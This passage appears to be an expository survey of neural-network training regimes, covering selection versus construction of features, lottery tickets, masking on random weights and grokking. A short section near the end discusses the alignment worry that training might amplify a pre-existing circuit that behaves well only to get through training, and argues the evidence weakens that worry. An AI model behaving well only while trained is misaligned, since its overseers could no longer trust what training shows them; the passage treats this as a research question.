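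The training data place a similar limit on any network's first layer. Every update to a unit's input weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so without weight decay the final weights are the starting weights plus a weighted sum of those inputs. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training photograph, its weights keep their random starting values however long training lasts.

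## Competition, pruning and lottery tickets in feature learning

In the previous section's examples, hidden units turned towards useful directions without competing, but those examples covered only the first step of training. Over more steps, units and features can compete to reduce the same errors. In some networks that learn features, large weights also grow faster than small ones, as large populations do, so their training resembles natural selection more than lazy training does.

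### Growth in proportion to size

The simplest example is a diagonal linear network, in which each input has a hidden unit to itself. Its output is Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, as in ordinary regression, but each weight is a square, wᵢ = uᵢ², and training adjusts the u's. (Each unit multiplies its input by u on the way in and by u again on the way out.) Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss falls as wᵢ increases. Gradient descent then changes uᵢ at the rate 2uᵢgᵢ, so wᵢ changes at the rate

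dwᵢ/dt = 4 · wᵢ · gᵢ

and grows in proportion to its current size.

Suppose that weights A and B both start at 0.001, and that g stays at 1 for A and 0.5 for B. When A reaches 0.5, it has grown 500-fold, while B has grown only by the square root of 500, or about 22-fold, to 0.022. A is now about 22 times as large as B. If both had started at zero and grown by addition, as the coefficients in a lazy network do, A would be only twice as large.

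Evolutionary theorists describe selection with the replicator equation, which Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, write as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a type's share of the population, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. If we divide each weight in the diagonal network by the sum of all the weights, the shares obey this equation exactly, with 4gᵢ as the fitness. In the example, A's share rises from 50% to 96%. Harper and Safyan also describe an additive counterpart, in which the change in a type's share does not depend on how common it already is. For some fitness functions, both equations describe gradient ascent on average fitness, but with different measures of distance between populations. Gradient descent can therefore be additive or multiplicative, depending on how the weights enter the network.

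Smaller starting weights make the selection stronger, although a weight that starts at exactly zero never grows. If A and B start at 0.1, A is only 2.2 times as large as B when A reaches 0.5. If they start at 0.000001, A is 707 times as large, but reaching 0.5 takes about twice as long as it does from 0.001.

The features in this network are its inputs. They exist before training, keep their form, and gain weight because of their effect on the loss, so they pass the first three tests for selection. To see whether they compete, we have to follow training until the network fits the data.

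### Sparse and spread-out solutions

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out where this training ends. In their version of the network, each coefficient βᵢ is the difference of two squares, so that it can be negative. Every u starts at the same value α, which makes the starting output zero. They proved that if training with very small steps reaches an exact fit, it is the exact fit with the smallest value of

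Q(β) = α² · Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so when α is large, training ends at the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as lazy training does. For large z, q(z) grows only slightly faster than z, so when α is tiny, training ends close to the lasso's solution, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, in which many coefficients are zero.

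We can apply the formula to the earlier case, which had one training example with answer 1 and two features with values 2 and 1. The lazy solution's weights were 0.4 and 0.2, and the lasso's were 0.5 and 0.

| Starting value α | Coefficient of stronger feature | Coefficient of weaker feature | Stronger feature's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 93% |
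| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

The two features compete. Alone, the weaker one would have ended with a coefficient of 1, but when α is 0.01 it ends at 0.007, because the stronger feature removes most of the error before the weaker one can grow much. In the lazy network, the competition disappeared when we tracked combinations of coefficients instead of individual ones. That change of coordinates doesn't work here, because the combinations don't grow in proportion to their own size.

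So a diagonal network with small starting weights passes all four tests. Yet the random draw of those weights explains little about which feature wins. Woodworth and colleagues show that the relative sizes of the starting weights affect the solution in the lazy regime, but not in the limit as α goes to zero. The example with constant gradients shows why. If B starts ten times as large as A, then when A reaches 0.5, B is ten times as large as it would have been from an equal start. B is then 0.22 if A started at 0.001, but only 0.007 if A started at 0.000001. With small enough starting weights, faster growth outweighs any fixed head start, and the data determine the growth rates.

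Real networks may be far from this limit. Woodworth and colleagues found that with squared weights, α may have to be exponentially small before the solution is nearly as sparse as the lasso's. With products of three or more weights, α need not be nearly as small. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) finds that the balance between layers also matters. In diagonal networks whose units have different input and output weights, the effective scale is α/(1 − s²), where s is zero when the two are balanced and approaches 1 as they become very unequal. At s = 0.99 the effective scale is about 50 times α, so a network with tiny starting weights can still reach a spread-out solution. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard starting weights were at the edge of the lazy regime. We should therefore expect ordinary networks to select less sharply than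 the bottom row of the table suggests.

### Learning strong patterns first

In a linear network with one hidden layer, every input connects to every hidden unit and the output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. The network can compute only linear functions, but its training dynamics are nonlinear because the two weight matrices are multiplied together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these dynamics by splitting the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two vary together.

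If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights are balanced and line up with the modes, the size u of a mode in the network obeys

τ · du/dt = 2u · (s − u)

where τ sets the unit of time. While u is small it grows in proportion to itself, and it levels off as it approaches s.

Suppose τ is 1 and two modes, with strengths 3 and 1, both start at u = 0.001. The mode of strength 3 reaches half its final size at t = 1.33. The other mode has then reached only 1.4% of its final size, and it doesn't get halfway until t = 3.45. In a lazy network where the errors in two patterns shrink at rates 3 and 1, the slower pattern would be 21% learned when the faster one was half learned. A lazy network learns each pattern smoothly, whereas each mode in the deep linear network stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly.

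In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, networks still followed these curves closely when their small random starting weights did not line up with the modes. A network with tanh units did too, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. Simon and colleagues list several things that strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time, including smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier gradients and weight decay. They also note that nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

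A network selects among modes only if it never learns some of them, whatever order it learns the rest in. When the starting weights line up with the modes and there are at least as many hidden units as modes, the modes do not affect each other and each reaches its full strength. With fewer hidden units, the modes compete. For example, a network with two hidden units and modes of strength 3, 2 and 1 ends training with only the two strongest. The gradient would also be zero if the network represented the modes of strength 3 and 1, but this state is unstable, and a slight disturbance lets the mode of strength 2 replace the mode of strength 1.

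The modes fit the description of pre-existing variants less well than the inputs of a diagonal network do. A random network contains a small amount of every mode, but the training data determine what the modes are, and the hidden units have to rotate to align with them. The modes may therefore undergo something like selection while the units that carry them change form.

### Races between pathways

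Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, extended this theory to networks with gates, which switch parts of a linear network on or off depending on the input. The gates let the network compute nonlinear functions. In the theory, researchers set the gates by hand.

One of their tasks has M kinds of input and M kinds of output, and the network has to connect any kind of input to any kind of output. In the version with real images, each kind of input was a different rotation of the same pictures, and each kind of output was a different rearrangement of the labels. A network could fit the data with a separate pathway for each of the M² combinations or with one pathway shared by all of them.

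The shared pathway learns faster because every combination contributes to its gradient. For M = 10 and weights of equal size, the theory predicts that the middle layer of a fully shared pathway grows 100 times as fast as that of a pathway devoted to one combination, and that the outer layers grow ten times as fast. If a network contains both kinds, the shared pathway removes most of the error before the others have grown.

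The winner of this race affects whether the network can handle combinations of input and output that were not in its training. Once training had paired each kind of input with about 40% of the kinds of output, the networks also handled the untrained combinations. This happened with handwritten digits, which had 10,000 combinations, and with small photographs, which had 1,600. Networks with large starting weights learned the trained combinations just as well but failed on the rest, because each kind of input kept its own random representation.

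Ordinary ReLU networks have no hand-set gates, but their possible solutions seem to compete on learning speed in a similar way. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) used a task with four data points that a network can solve in two ways. It can separate the classes with a flat boundary across a gap of width 2Δ, or compute the exclusive-or of two other inputs, which requires a nonlinear boundary. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues built a gated linear network for each solution and calculated how fast it would learn. A ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever was faster. It switched to exclusive-or when Δ fell below about 0.82, although the flat boundary works for any gap above zero.

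In a second task, the right answers depended partly on which of three contexts applied. Each of the ReLU network's context-dependent pathways was active in two contexts rather than one. Each also produced some wrong outputs, which the other pathways cancelled, so these pathways depended on each other as well as competing.

A pathway can win such a race without doing anything useful before training, as long as it learns quickly. Similarly, if a school taught every applicant for a term and kept those who improved most, it would be selecting its pupils, but they would still have learned to read there. The race explains why the shared pathway dominates, but the pathway came to work because its weights were trained.

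### Competition among hidden units

Individual units may compete in a similar way. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer on sparse parity, a task whose answer depends on whether the number of negative values among a few relevant inputs is even or odd. They trained the networks with weight decay and added noise. Practically no unit matched the target with 100 training examples, but with 1,000, a few matched it strongly while most still did not.

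They propose that this happens because all the units respond to the same errors. Units that happen to start better aligned with the task receive larger updates, which align them further. As these units reduce the errors, the others receive smaller and smaller gradients, and weight decay shrinks their weights. Some units had the same kind of head start in the previous section's squared-target example.

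To test the idea, Göring and colleagues compared two theories. In the simpler one, each unit responds only to the average behaviour of the others. This theory roughly predicted how much data the network needed before it began to learn features, but greatly underestimated how much the network improved afterwards. The second theory also let the typical size of the weights differ between inputs, so that the weights on relevant inputs could grow, and it matched the trained networks' error.

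This is good evidence that training selects inputs, but weaker evidence that it selects units with a head start. The researchers infer the head start from the final weights and call it a hypothesis. With this kind of noisy training, the distribution of final weights after a long enough run does not depend on the starting weights, so the final weights can show that a few units specialised, but not that those units started ahead. The successful units also gained weight on the relevant inputs, so their features changed during training.

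### Selecting from every possible unit

We can also think of feature learning as selection from all the units a network could have. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) treats a ReLU unit's input and output weights as a single vector with length r and direction η. Doubling all of a unit's weights quadruples its contribution, so the unit contributes r² times what a unit of length 1 in the same direction would. If we imagine a dictionary with an entry for every direction, a network assigns r² to each entry it uses and zero to the rest.

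*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) identifies which dictionary entries training favours in an infinitely wide classifier. If the starting weights cover every direction and training converges, the network separates the two classes by the widest margin available for a given total size of the coefficients on its entries. The proof covers units that square the ReLU's output, and simulations suggest that ordinary ReLU units behave similarly. Limiting this total is equivalent to applying the lasso's penalty to an infinite dictionary, so it favours solutions with few entries. For n training examples, there is always a best solution with at most n entries. If only the output weights train, the penalty applies to squared coefficients instead, and the result is a kernel method, which spreads the fit over many units. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable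 Programming* credits networks that are not lazy with "high-dimensional feature selection", probably referring to this contrast.

The comparison with the lasso describes the result of training. To see whether the process is also selection, we can split each unit's movement into a change of length and a change of direction. Let b(η) be the rate at which the loss would fall if the network used slightly more of entry η. Then

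d(r²)/dt = 4 · r² · b(η)

dη/dt = ∇b(η)

where ∇b(η) is the direction in which b rises fastest. The equation for r² is the same as the diagonal network's. It describes selection, since useful entries grow in proportion to their size and the entries themselves do not change. The equation for η moves each unit towards more useful directions, which changes what the unit computes.

If its units' directions stayed fixed, a network could use only the entries it started with, and when the input is high-dimensional these are usually far from the directions it needs. Growth can't add new entries, because an entry whose amount is zero stays at zero. A finite network reaches a new entry only when one of its units turns towards it.

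A unit that is only possible is therefore not the kind of variant that selection requires. Treating it as one has the same weakness as treating every function in the tangent space as a lottery ticket. An infinitely wide network can contain all the units at the start, but Bach and Chizat say they have no practical estimate of how many units a finite network needs to approximate it. For real networks, the dictionary is a good guide to which solutions training tends to reach, but it isn't a list of features the network had at the start.

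### Lottery tickets

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's 2018 lottery ticket experiments concern subnetworks that are already present before training. They trained a network, deleted the weights that ended up smallest, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained the resulting subnetwork alone. By repeating this cycle on small image classifiers, they found subnetworks with less than a fifth of the original weights that matched the full network's accuracy in a similar number of training steps. When they gave such a subnetwork new random weights, it learned more slowly and did worse, so its success depended on its starting values as well as its connections.

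At most, this result shows that some subnetworks start out more trainable than others. People often summarise it more strongly, saying that a random network contains a subnetwork that is already good at the task, and that training strengthens it and weakens the others. But a ticket has to be trained, so its features change. One commenter on *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis* objected that the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training uses the ticket. The subnetwork can do well when trained by itself, but its weights may change differently when the rest of the network is present.

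The original procedure, which returns the surviving weights to their random starting values, fails in larger networks. Frankle and Carbin, working with Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, found that it works again if the weights go back to their values from early in training, between 0.1% and 7% of the way through. So the data have already shaped a large network by the time it contains a winning ticket. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that an image classifier's kernel changes fastest in the first few passes through the data.

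Rewinding also weakens the inference from the small networks that if a subnetwork does just as well without the deleted weights, those weights were useless from the beginning. A rewound ticket inherits values that the full network learned with all its weights present, so the deleted weights may have helped early on.

### Masks on random weights

Other researchers have found subnetworks that work with their original random weights, by training only a mask that keeps some connections and cuts the others. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), by Hattie Zhou and colleagues, reported about 65% accuracy with this method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues (2019) then found a subnetwork of a large random network that matched ResNet-34, a smaller, fully trained network, on the much harder ImageNet photographs.

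Simple arithmetic makes these results less surprising. Twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 have 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, so for almost any target between −1 and 1, some subset adds up to within 0.0001 of it. A mask can therefore approximate the weights of a target network by keeping suitable subsets of random weights, so a random network doesn't have to be enormously larger than the target network to contain a good approximation of it. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post used a result of this kind to argue that a dog detector could well be present at the start, but added that a circuit's presence doesn't mean gradient descent can easily find it.

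The mask, however, contains a lot of information, because a mask over a million weights is a million yes-or-no choices, and the training data guide all of them. The random weights contain no information about dogs. Wentworth therefore argued that pruning does much of the optimisation, and agreed with Zhou and colleagues that "masking is training".

Wentworth also objected that cutting connections changes what the remaining units compute. For example, a single ReLU unit with weights 1 and −1 outputs 0 when its inputs are 2 and 3, but outputs 2 if the second connection is cut. The units of a buried dog detector therefore might not respond to dogs at all in the intact network, and Wentworth concluded that nothing would make gradient descent strengthen them. Another commenter suggested that each connection belongs to many possible circuits, good and bad, and that the gradient reflects the balance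 of their contributions. This might work for a small circuit in which each connection reduces the loss a little by itself, but it is much harder to see how it could work for a circuit that is useful only after thousands of other connections have been removed.

Masking therefore gives little support to the idea that ordinary training selects existing circuits. It leaves the weights unchanged but changes the units' functions, which the first two tests are about.

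### What random networks already represent

Researchers can also look for useful features in random networks without pruning them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. They then trained a linear decoder, a regression on a layer's outputs, to identify each property from an untrained image classifier. The decoder identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In another set of images, each showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. The decoder identified each of the two letters more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

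Training the network to classify one property made that property easier to decode. Irrelevant properties became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but they did not disappear. When two properties predicted the label equally well, the network represented one much more strongly than the other. It represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, which matched how easily each could be decoded before training. In some layers, the less strongly represented property was harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In separate experiments with binary strings, a simple feature sometimes suppressed a more complicated one that predicted the label better.

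These are the most selection-like results from nonlinear networks. Several properties can be decoded before training, training strengthens some and weakens others, and their initial order predicts the outcome. But a decodable property isn't necessarily a feature of the network, because the decoder is trained on labels and combines thousands of outputs into a sum that the untrained network never computed. Random layers also preserve much of the information in an image, and colour is easy to read from the pixels anyway. The order was the same in two architectures, which suggests that it depends more on how hard each property is to extract from the images than on lucky initial weights.

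Experiments with transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have similar results and raise similar doubts. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas (2024) kept all the internal layers at their random initial values and trained only the layers that convert symbols to numbers at the input and numbers back to symbols at the output. These models learned to add numbers, match brackets and recall associated items, though they were much worse than fully trained ones at modelling language. The internal weights never changed, but the trained input layer determines which of the many functions in the random layers the model uses, so it acts partly like a mask.

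Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's outputs down into many directions, few of which are active at once, and researchers use it to find directions with a recognisable meaning. An automated test rated the directions from the random transformers about as interpretable as those from trained models. Much of this meaning probably comes from the text, rather than from meaningful features already present in the random transformers. A random layer still responds differently to different words, and a direction that responds to a single word is easy to interpret even if it is of no use in a computation. If the meaning does come largely from the text, high scores for a trained model are weak evidence that training built those features.

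### Unwanted circuits at the start

What random networks contain has also come up in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2021 Abram Demski and others discussed the worry, based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, that training might amplify unwanted circuits already present in a random network, such as one that behaves well only to get through training. Trying to stop training from building such a circuit would not help, because the circuit would exist before training began.

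The masking results lend little support to this worry. They show that a large random network contains almost any small circuit, harmful or harmless, in the sense that some mask would reveal it, but this doesn't by itself lead gradient descent to amplify that circuit. Multiplicative growth can amplify a faint feature enormously, but only if the feature already affects the loss in the intact network. This is plausible for a preference for colour over shape, but much less plausible for a circuit that would have to represent the training process and plan around it, because a random network is very unlikely to contain so many parts that already work together.

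The evidence from larger networks changes the worry without fully removing it. If winning tickets appear only after some training, they come from the pool of subnetworks that early training produced, and developers can still influence that pool through the data. Post-training starts from a network that has already learned a great deal, so a circuit it amplifies need not have arisen by chance.

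## What each regime can learn: proofs and experiments

A network that learns features can form units unlike any it had at random initialization. These units may not be why it performs well, since a lazy network trained on the same data might do equally well without them. To find out whether learning features improves performance, theorists have proved that models with fixed features cannot learn certain targets from a limited number of examples, and experimenters have trained similar networks in both regimes.

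### The cost of fixed features

A cubic function of 100 inputs can have 171,700 terms of degree three, such as x₁x₂x₃ or x₁²x₅, each with its own coefficient. For d inputs, the number is roughly d³/6. Theorists usually drop the constant and write d³, which is a million for 100 inputs. Without further information, no method can learn an arbitrary cubic from many fewer examples than the cubic has coefficients.

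Some cubics are much simpler. The function (u·x)³ depends on the input only through one direction u, so only 100 numbers are unknown. A kernel method can't take advantage of this, because its trained function is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, xⱼ), which depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions and u could be any direction. There are then 171,600 independent purely cubic patterns, and n fixed functions can capture, on average, at most n/171,600 of the target's purely cubic part, or about 6% with 10,000 examples. The argument applies to any kernel chosen without knowledge of u.

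More generally, the NTK needs about dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k, according to the summary of earlier work in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023). Two-layer networks that learn features can learn some high-degree polynomials from a number of examples proportional to d, if every training step uses fresh examples. Once their units have turned towards u, they only have to fit a function of one variable.

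The theorem by Damian and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025; also published as *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*) lists it among similar results. Ignoring constants and the accuracy required, the network needs d²r + d·rᵖ examples for a polynomial of degree p in r of d directions. For a cubic in one direction out of 100, that is about 10,000 examples, still far below a million.

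The theorem also requires the target's average second derivatives to reveal every relevant direction. If z = u·x follows a standard normal distribution, z³ + z² meets this condition, but z³ − 3z does not, because its second derivative, 6z, averages to zero. Its slope, 3z² − 3, also averages to zero, so it has no linear part to reveal u in the first gradient step. The pull on a unit towards u is then roughly proportional to the square of their cosine similarity. A random unit in 100 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.1, so the pull starts at about 1% of its eventual strength. In 10,000 dimensions, it starts at about 0.01%. By the standard analysis, gradient descent that uses each example once needs about d² examples for this target, compared with d for one with a linear part, so it still has an advantage over a kernel, but a smaller one.

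For other targets, a network can find the relevant inputs one at a time. Göring and colleagues used a function of 30 inputs, each 1 or −1, that adds up eight products, including x₇, x₂x₇, x₀x₂x₇ and one product of seven inputs. Theorists call this a staircase function because the terms can be put in an order where each adds at most one new input. Once a network responds to x₇, the term x₂x₇ produces a gradient towards x₂, and so on. If the target were only the seven-input product, there would be no shorter terms for the network to learn first. With more than about 1,000 examples, networks with four hidden layers of 400 units had errors orders of magnitude below those of their NTKs. The same happened with polynomials of degree five in three directions of a 20-dimensional input.

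These results count against fixed features only for methods that spread their weight over them, as kernel regression does. The lasso could in principle learn the staircase function by selecting eight terms from a list of all 2³⁰ (about a billion) products of the inputs. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a few hundred or a few thousand might be enough. Learning from few examples therefore doesn't rule out selection from a huge pool. But the networks had only 1,600 hidden units and about half a million weights, while there are over two million products of seven inputs alone. Their initial features could not have included most of the list, which makes construction the better explanation.

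The data also limit which features any method can find. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied a student that learns from a wide teacher network whose units vary in importance. They derived that the student can recover unit i only if

(n/d) · vᵢ² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold, where vᵢ is the unit's output weight, Δ the noise in the answers and ε the error that remains. As the data increase, the teacher's units become recoverable one after another, each abruptly. If the weights fall off as 1/i, the number of recoverable units grows as √(n/d), so 100 times as much data reveals ten times as many. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations agree with it. Networks trained by a standard method came close to the predicted limits when their width roughly matched the number of recoverable units.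 Wider ones did worse, because they fitted directions that the data did not determine.

### Training both ways on the same data

The targets in these proofs suit networks that learn features, but photographs may not. Geiger and colleagues also compared test errors in the experiments where they varied the output scale. They used 10,000 images at a time, with the classes merged at random into two groups. Some networks were fully connected, meaning every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Others were convolutional, applying the same small filters at every position in the image.

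| Network | Images | Regime with the lower test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | Digits, letters, clothes or CIFAR-10 photographs | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | Digits compressed to 10 numbers each | Feature learning, by a little |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 photographs | Feature learning |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Clothes | Unclear, best at an intermediate scale |

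Lazy fully connected networks still did better on the pictures of clothes when Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 networks, so unlucky starting weights don't explain the difference. They trained the convolutional networks with Adam, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. Adam doesn't explain the contrast with fully connected networks, since those also did better when lazy if trained with Adam on CIFAR-10.

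*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) offers an explanation for why learning features can hurt a fully connected network on images. Fully connected networks are good at learning to ignore irrelevant directions in the input. But a photograph's label depends on more than a few directions, and it mostly stays the same when the picture shifts or stretches slightly. Convolutional networks learn to ignore these deformations, while fully connected networks become worse at ignoring them as they train. A fully connected network can therefore construct features that fit its training images but make its predictions on new images worse, in which case it would do better to keep its random initial features.

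For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, Geiger and colleagues report that the test error fell roughly as n^(−1/3) in the lazy regime and n^(−1/2) with feature learning, where n is the number of training examples. At these rates, cutting the error tenfold would require 1,000 times as much data in the lazy regime and 100 times as much with feature learning.

In 2019 and 2020, researchers disagreed about whether kernels could match networks on real images. A 2025 comparison by Göring and colleagues suggests that the answer depends on the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the NTK of a modern convolutional network performed about as well as the network until the training set reached roughly 10,000 images. The researchers attribute the kernel's success to its bias toward smooth, local patterns, which suits natural images well. This fits the view of Lavie and colleagues that feature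 learning saves the most data when the starting kernel suits the task poorly.

Comparisons are cleaner still when both runs start from identical weights. In *Lazy vs hasty*, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, then trained an 18-layer image classifier normally and with its output scale multiplied by 100, which makes training lazy. Both networks learned the correctly labelled images first. The lazy network began to memorise the wrong labels when its loss on the correct ones was still 1.5, while the normally trained network began only when that loss had fallen to 1.25. The normally trained network, which learned features, also reached a lower best test loss. In a two-dimensional toy problem, however, with both networks at the same training loss, the feature-learning network did better in large areas of a single class and the lazy network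 did better around small disks.

The same-different task from *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* gives the largest differences. The network trains on pairs drawn from L symbols, each a random list of d numbers, and then has to judge pairs of symbols that it has never received. The researchers estimate the accuracy of a network in the rich regime as

½ + ½ · Φ(√(2L(L − 1) / (13(π − 2))))

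where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below s. This gives 91% for three symbols and 97% for five, whatever d is, and simulations agreed. For lazy networks, they prove that a number of symbols proportional to d² is enough. That is an upper limit and doesn't show that they need so many, but in simulations their needs did grow at about that rate. Since the features that cancel matching inputs appear only in the rich networks, this is good evidence that those features explain the performance.

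More feature learning does not always improve performance. In one experiment, networks judged whether two CIFAR-100 photographs belonged to the same class, and the network whose features changed most did worst, perhaps because it overfitted. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise finds that regimes between lazy and rich generalise best on some tasks.

*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies a single step of feature learning and identifies the settings where it gives a lower error than the best fixed-feature estimator.

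Some experiments also show how a changed feature helps. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025), networks received the sines and cosines of two angles and had to output whether exactly one of the sines was positive (an exclusive-or). The training data omitted one region of angles. Networks with small starting weights learned to ignore the cosines and gave correct answers in the missing region. Networks with large starting weights kept a random mixture of all four inputs and failed there. A network that ignores cosines treats two angles with the same sine identically, so it can apply what it learned about one to the other.

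### Grokking

On some tasks, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply. Researchers call this grokking. The usual example is modular addition, in which the network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed prime p.

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay as a late move from lazy training to feature learning. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, much as kernel regression would, and only later learns features that generalise. They expect this when the starting kernel suits the task poorly, the network starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalise but not so much that training and test losses fall together.

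The main example is a two-layer network that learns ½(β·x)², where β is an unknown direction in D dimensions. The starting kernel needs about D²/(2ε) examples, where ε sets how strongly the units respond to squares. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, that is 10,000 examples, while a network that turns towards β needs closer to 100. Grokking should therefore occur when the training set size is between these two numbers. In the experiments, a larger output scale lengthened the delay before the network generalized, and a small one removed it. The network grokked without weight decay, and its weights grew during training, which contradicts earlier explanations based on shrinking weights.

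Later theory supports this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) divides training into a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads to the rich one. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple layered linear models first, treats grokking as the result of a poorly chosen starting scale.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes the same delay as a move between basins, which are regions of weight space where the training loss is nearly zero. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, compares basins by how quickly their volume shrinks as the permitted excess loss δ decreases. Apart from logarithmic factors, the volume is proportional to δ^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For example, if a single weight w has loss w², the loss is below 0.0001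 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, the range is −0.1 to 0.1. The second basin is ten times as wide at this tolerance, and its λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

If two basins fit n examples equally well, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the smaller λ by a factor of about n raised to the power of the difference between their λ values. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 5, the factor is 10¹⁵. Cullen and colleagues propose that the network first reaches a memorising basin with a large λ and later moves to a generalising one with a smaller λ. They trained networks of 1,024 units on modular addition with p = 53, from 100 random starts. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed.

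Their formulas do not predict this measured fall. For these networks, the formulas give λ = 80,896 for the generalising solution and at most 27,136 for the lazy one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the lazy formula counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also warn that the first figure would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct units.

The two explanations of grokking don't conflict. Cullen and colleagues identify the memorising basin with lazy training and cite Kumar and colleagues for the transition. Their theory concerns which solution is preferable, and they say it doesn't explain how gradient descent gets from one solution to the other. Even in "basin selection", the network has to form the features that belong to the generalising basin rather than select them. As with the tickets in the tangent space, a training run doesn't weigh all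 the options at once the way a Bayesian learner does.

*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) poses a stronger challenge to the lazy-to-rich account. Kumar and colleagues had also removed grokking from a small transformer by changing its output scale α, dividing the learning rate by α² to compensate. That correction works for plain gradient descent on squared error, but Adam already rescales the gradients, so with α = 10 the division makes the steps 100 times smaller and also weakens the weight decay. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger output scale generalised sooner. They also found that the last hidden layer's features changed throughout training, including before the network generalised.

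For small transformers, then, grokking probably isn't when features begin to change, but it could still be when they become useful. Singh and colleagues tracked how clearly the network represented numbers as periodic waves, which it can combine to do modular addition. Variants of the network in which this pattern appeared earlier also generalised earlier.

### How much features change and how much they help

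Göring and colleagues distinguish the strength of feature learning (how much the features change) from the quality of the features. They measure quality by the difference in test error between kernel regression with the network's NTK and the trained network on the same data. A common measure of strength is the change in the kernel, ignoring its overall size.

To compare strength with quality, they trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. A network can memorise shuffled labels but can't learn anything from them that applies to new examples. If strength tracked quality, it should be clearly lower for shuffled labels. On CIFAR-10 it was not. On the staircase function, true labels did produce a larger change in the kernel once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and left the test error almost unchanged. (These networks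 trained with a version of Adam, so the multiplier may not have made them lazy in the usual way.)

A second measure, the number of directions in the last hidden layer that account for 95% of the trained function, also failed to distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. When Göring and colleagues instead measured how well the leading directions could represent the correct function, the result followed the test error closely, but this measure requires knowing the correct function in advance.

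The proofs that a method with fixed features needs more data for cubics and staircases still hold. But researchers often see that a network's features changed a great deal and conclude that the change explains its performance, and the finding undermines that inference. A network that memorises random labels also changes its features a great deal, and the data direct those changes too. By the tests for construction, it may have built new features, but they are useful only for recalling its training set. Göring and colleagues also note that a network whose initial kernel already suits the task can generalise well while changing very little.

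Geiger and colleagues came closer to a causal test by running kernel regression with a trained network's final kernel, which did about as well as the network itself. Kernel regression only fits coefficients to fixed features, so the difference in performance between the trained network and its lazy counterpart must come almost entirely from the changed tangent features. Their main experiments used fully connected networks on pictures of clothes, where lazy training did better, so the changed features explain why the trained network did worse there.

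## Which regime pretraining of large language models is in

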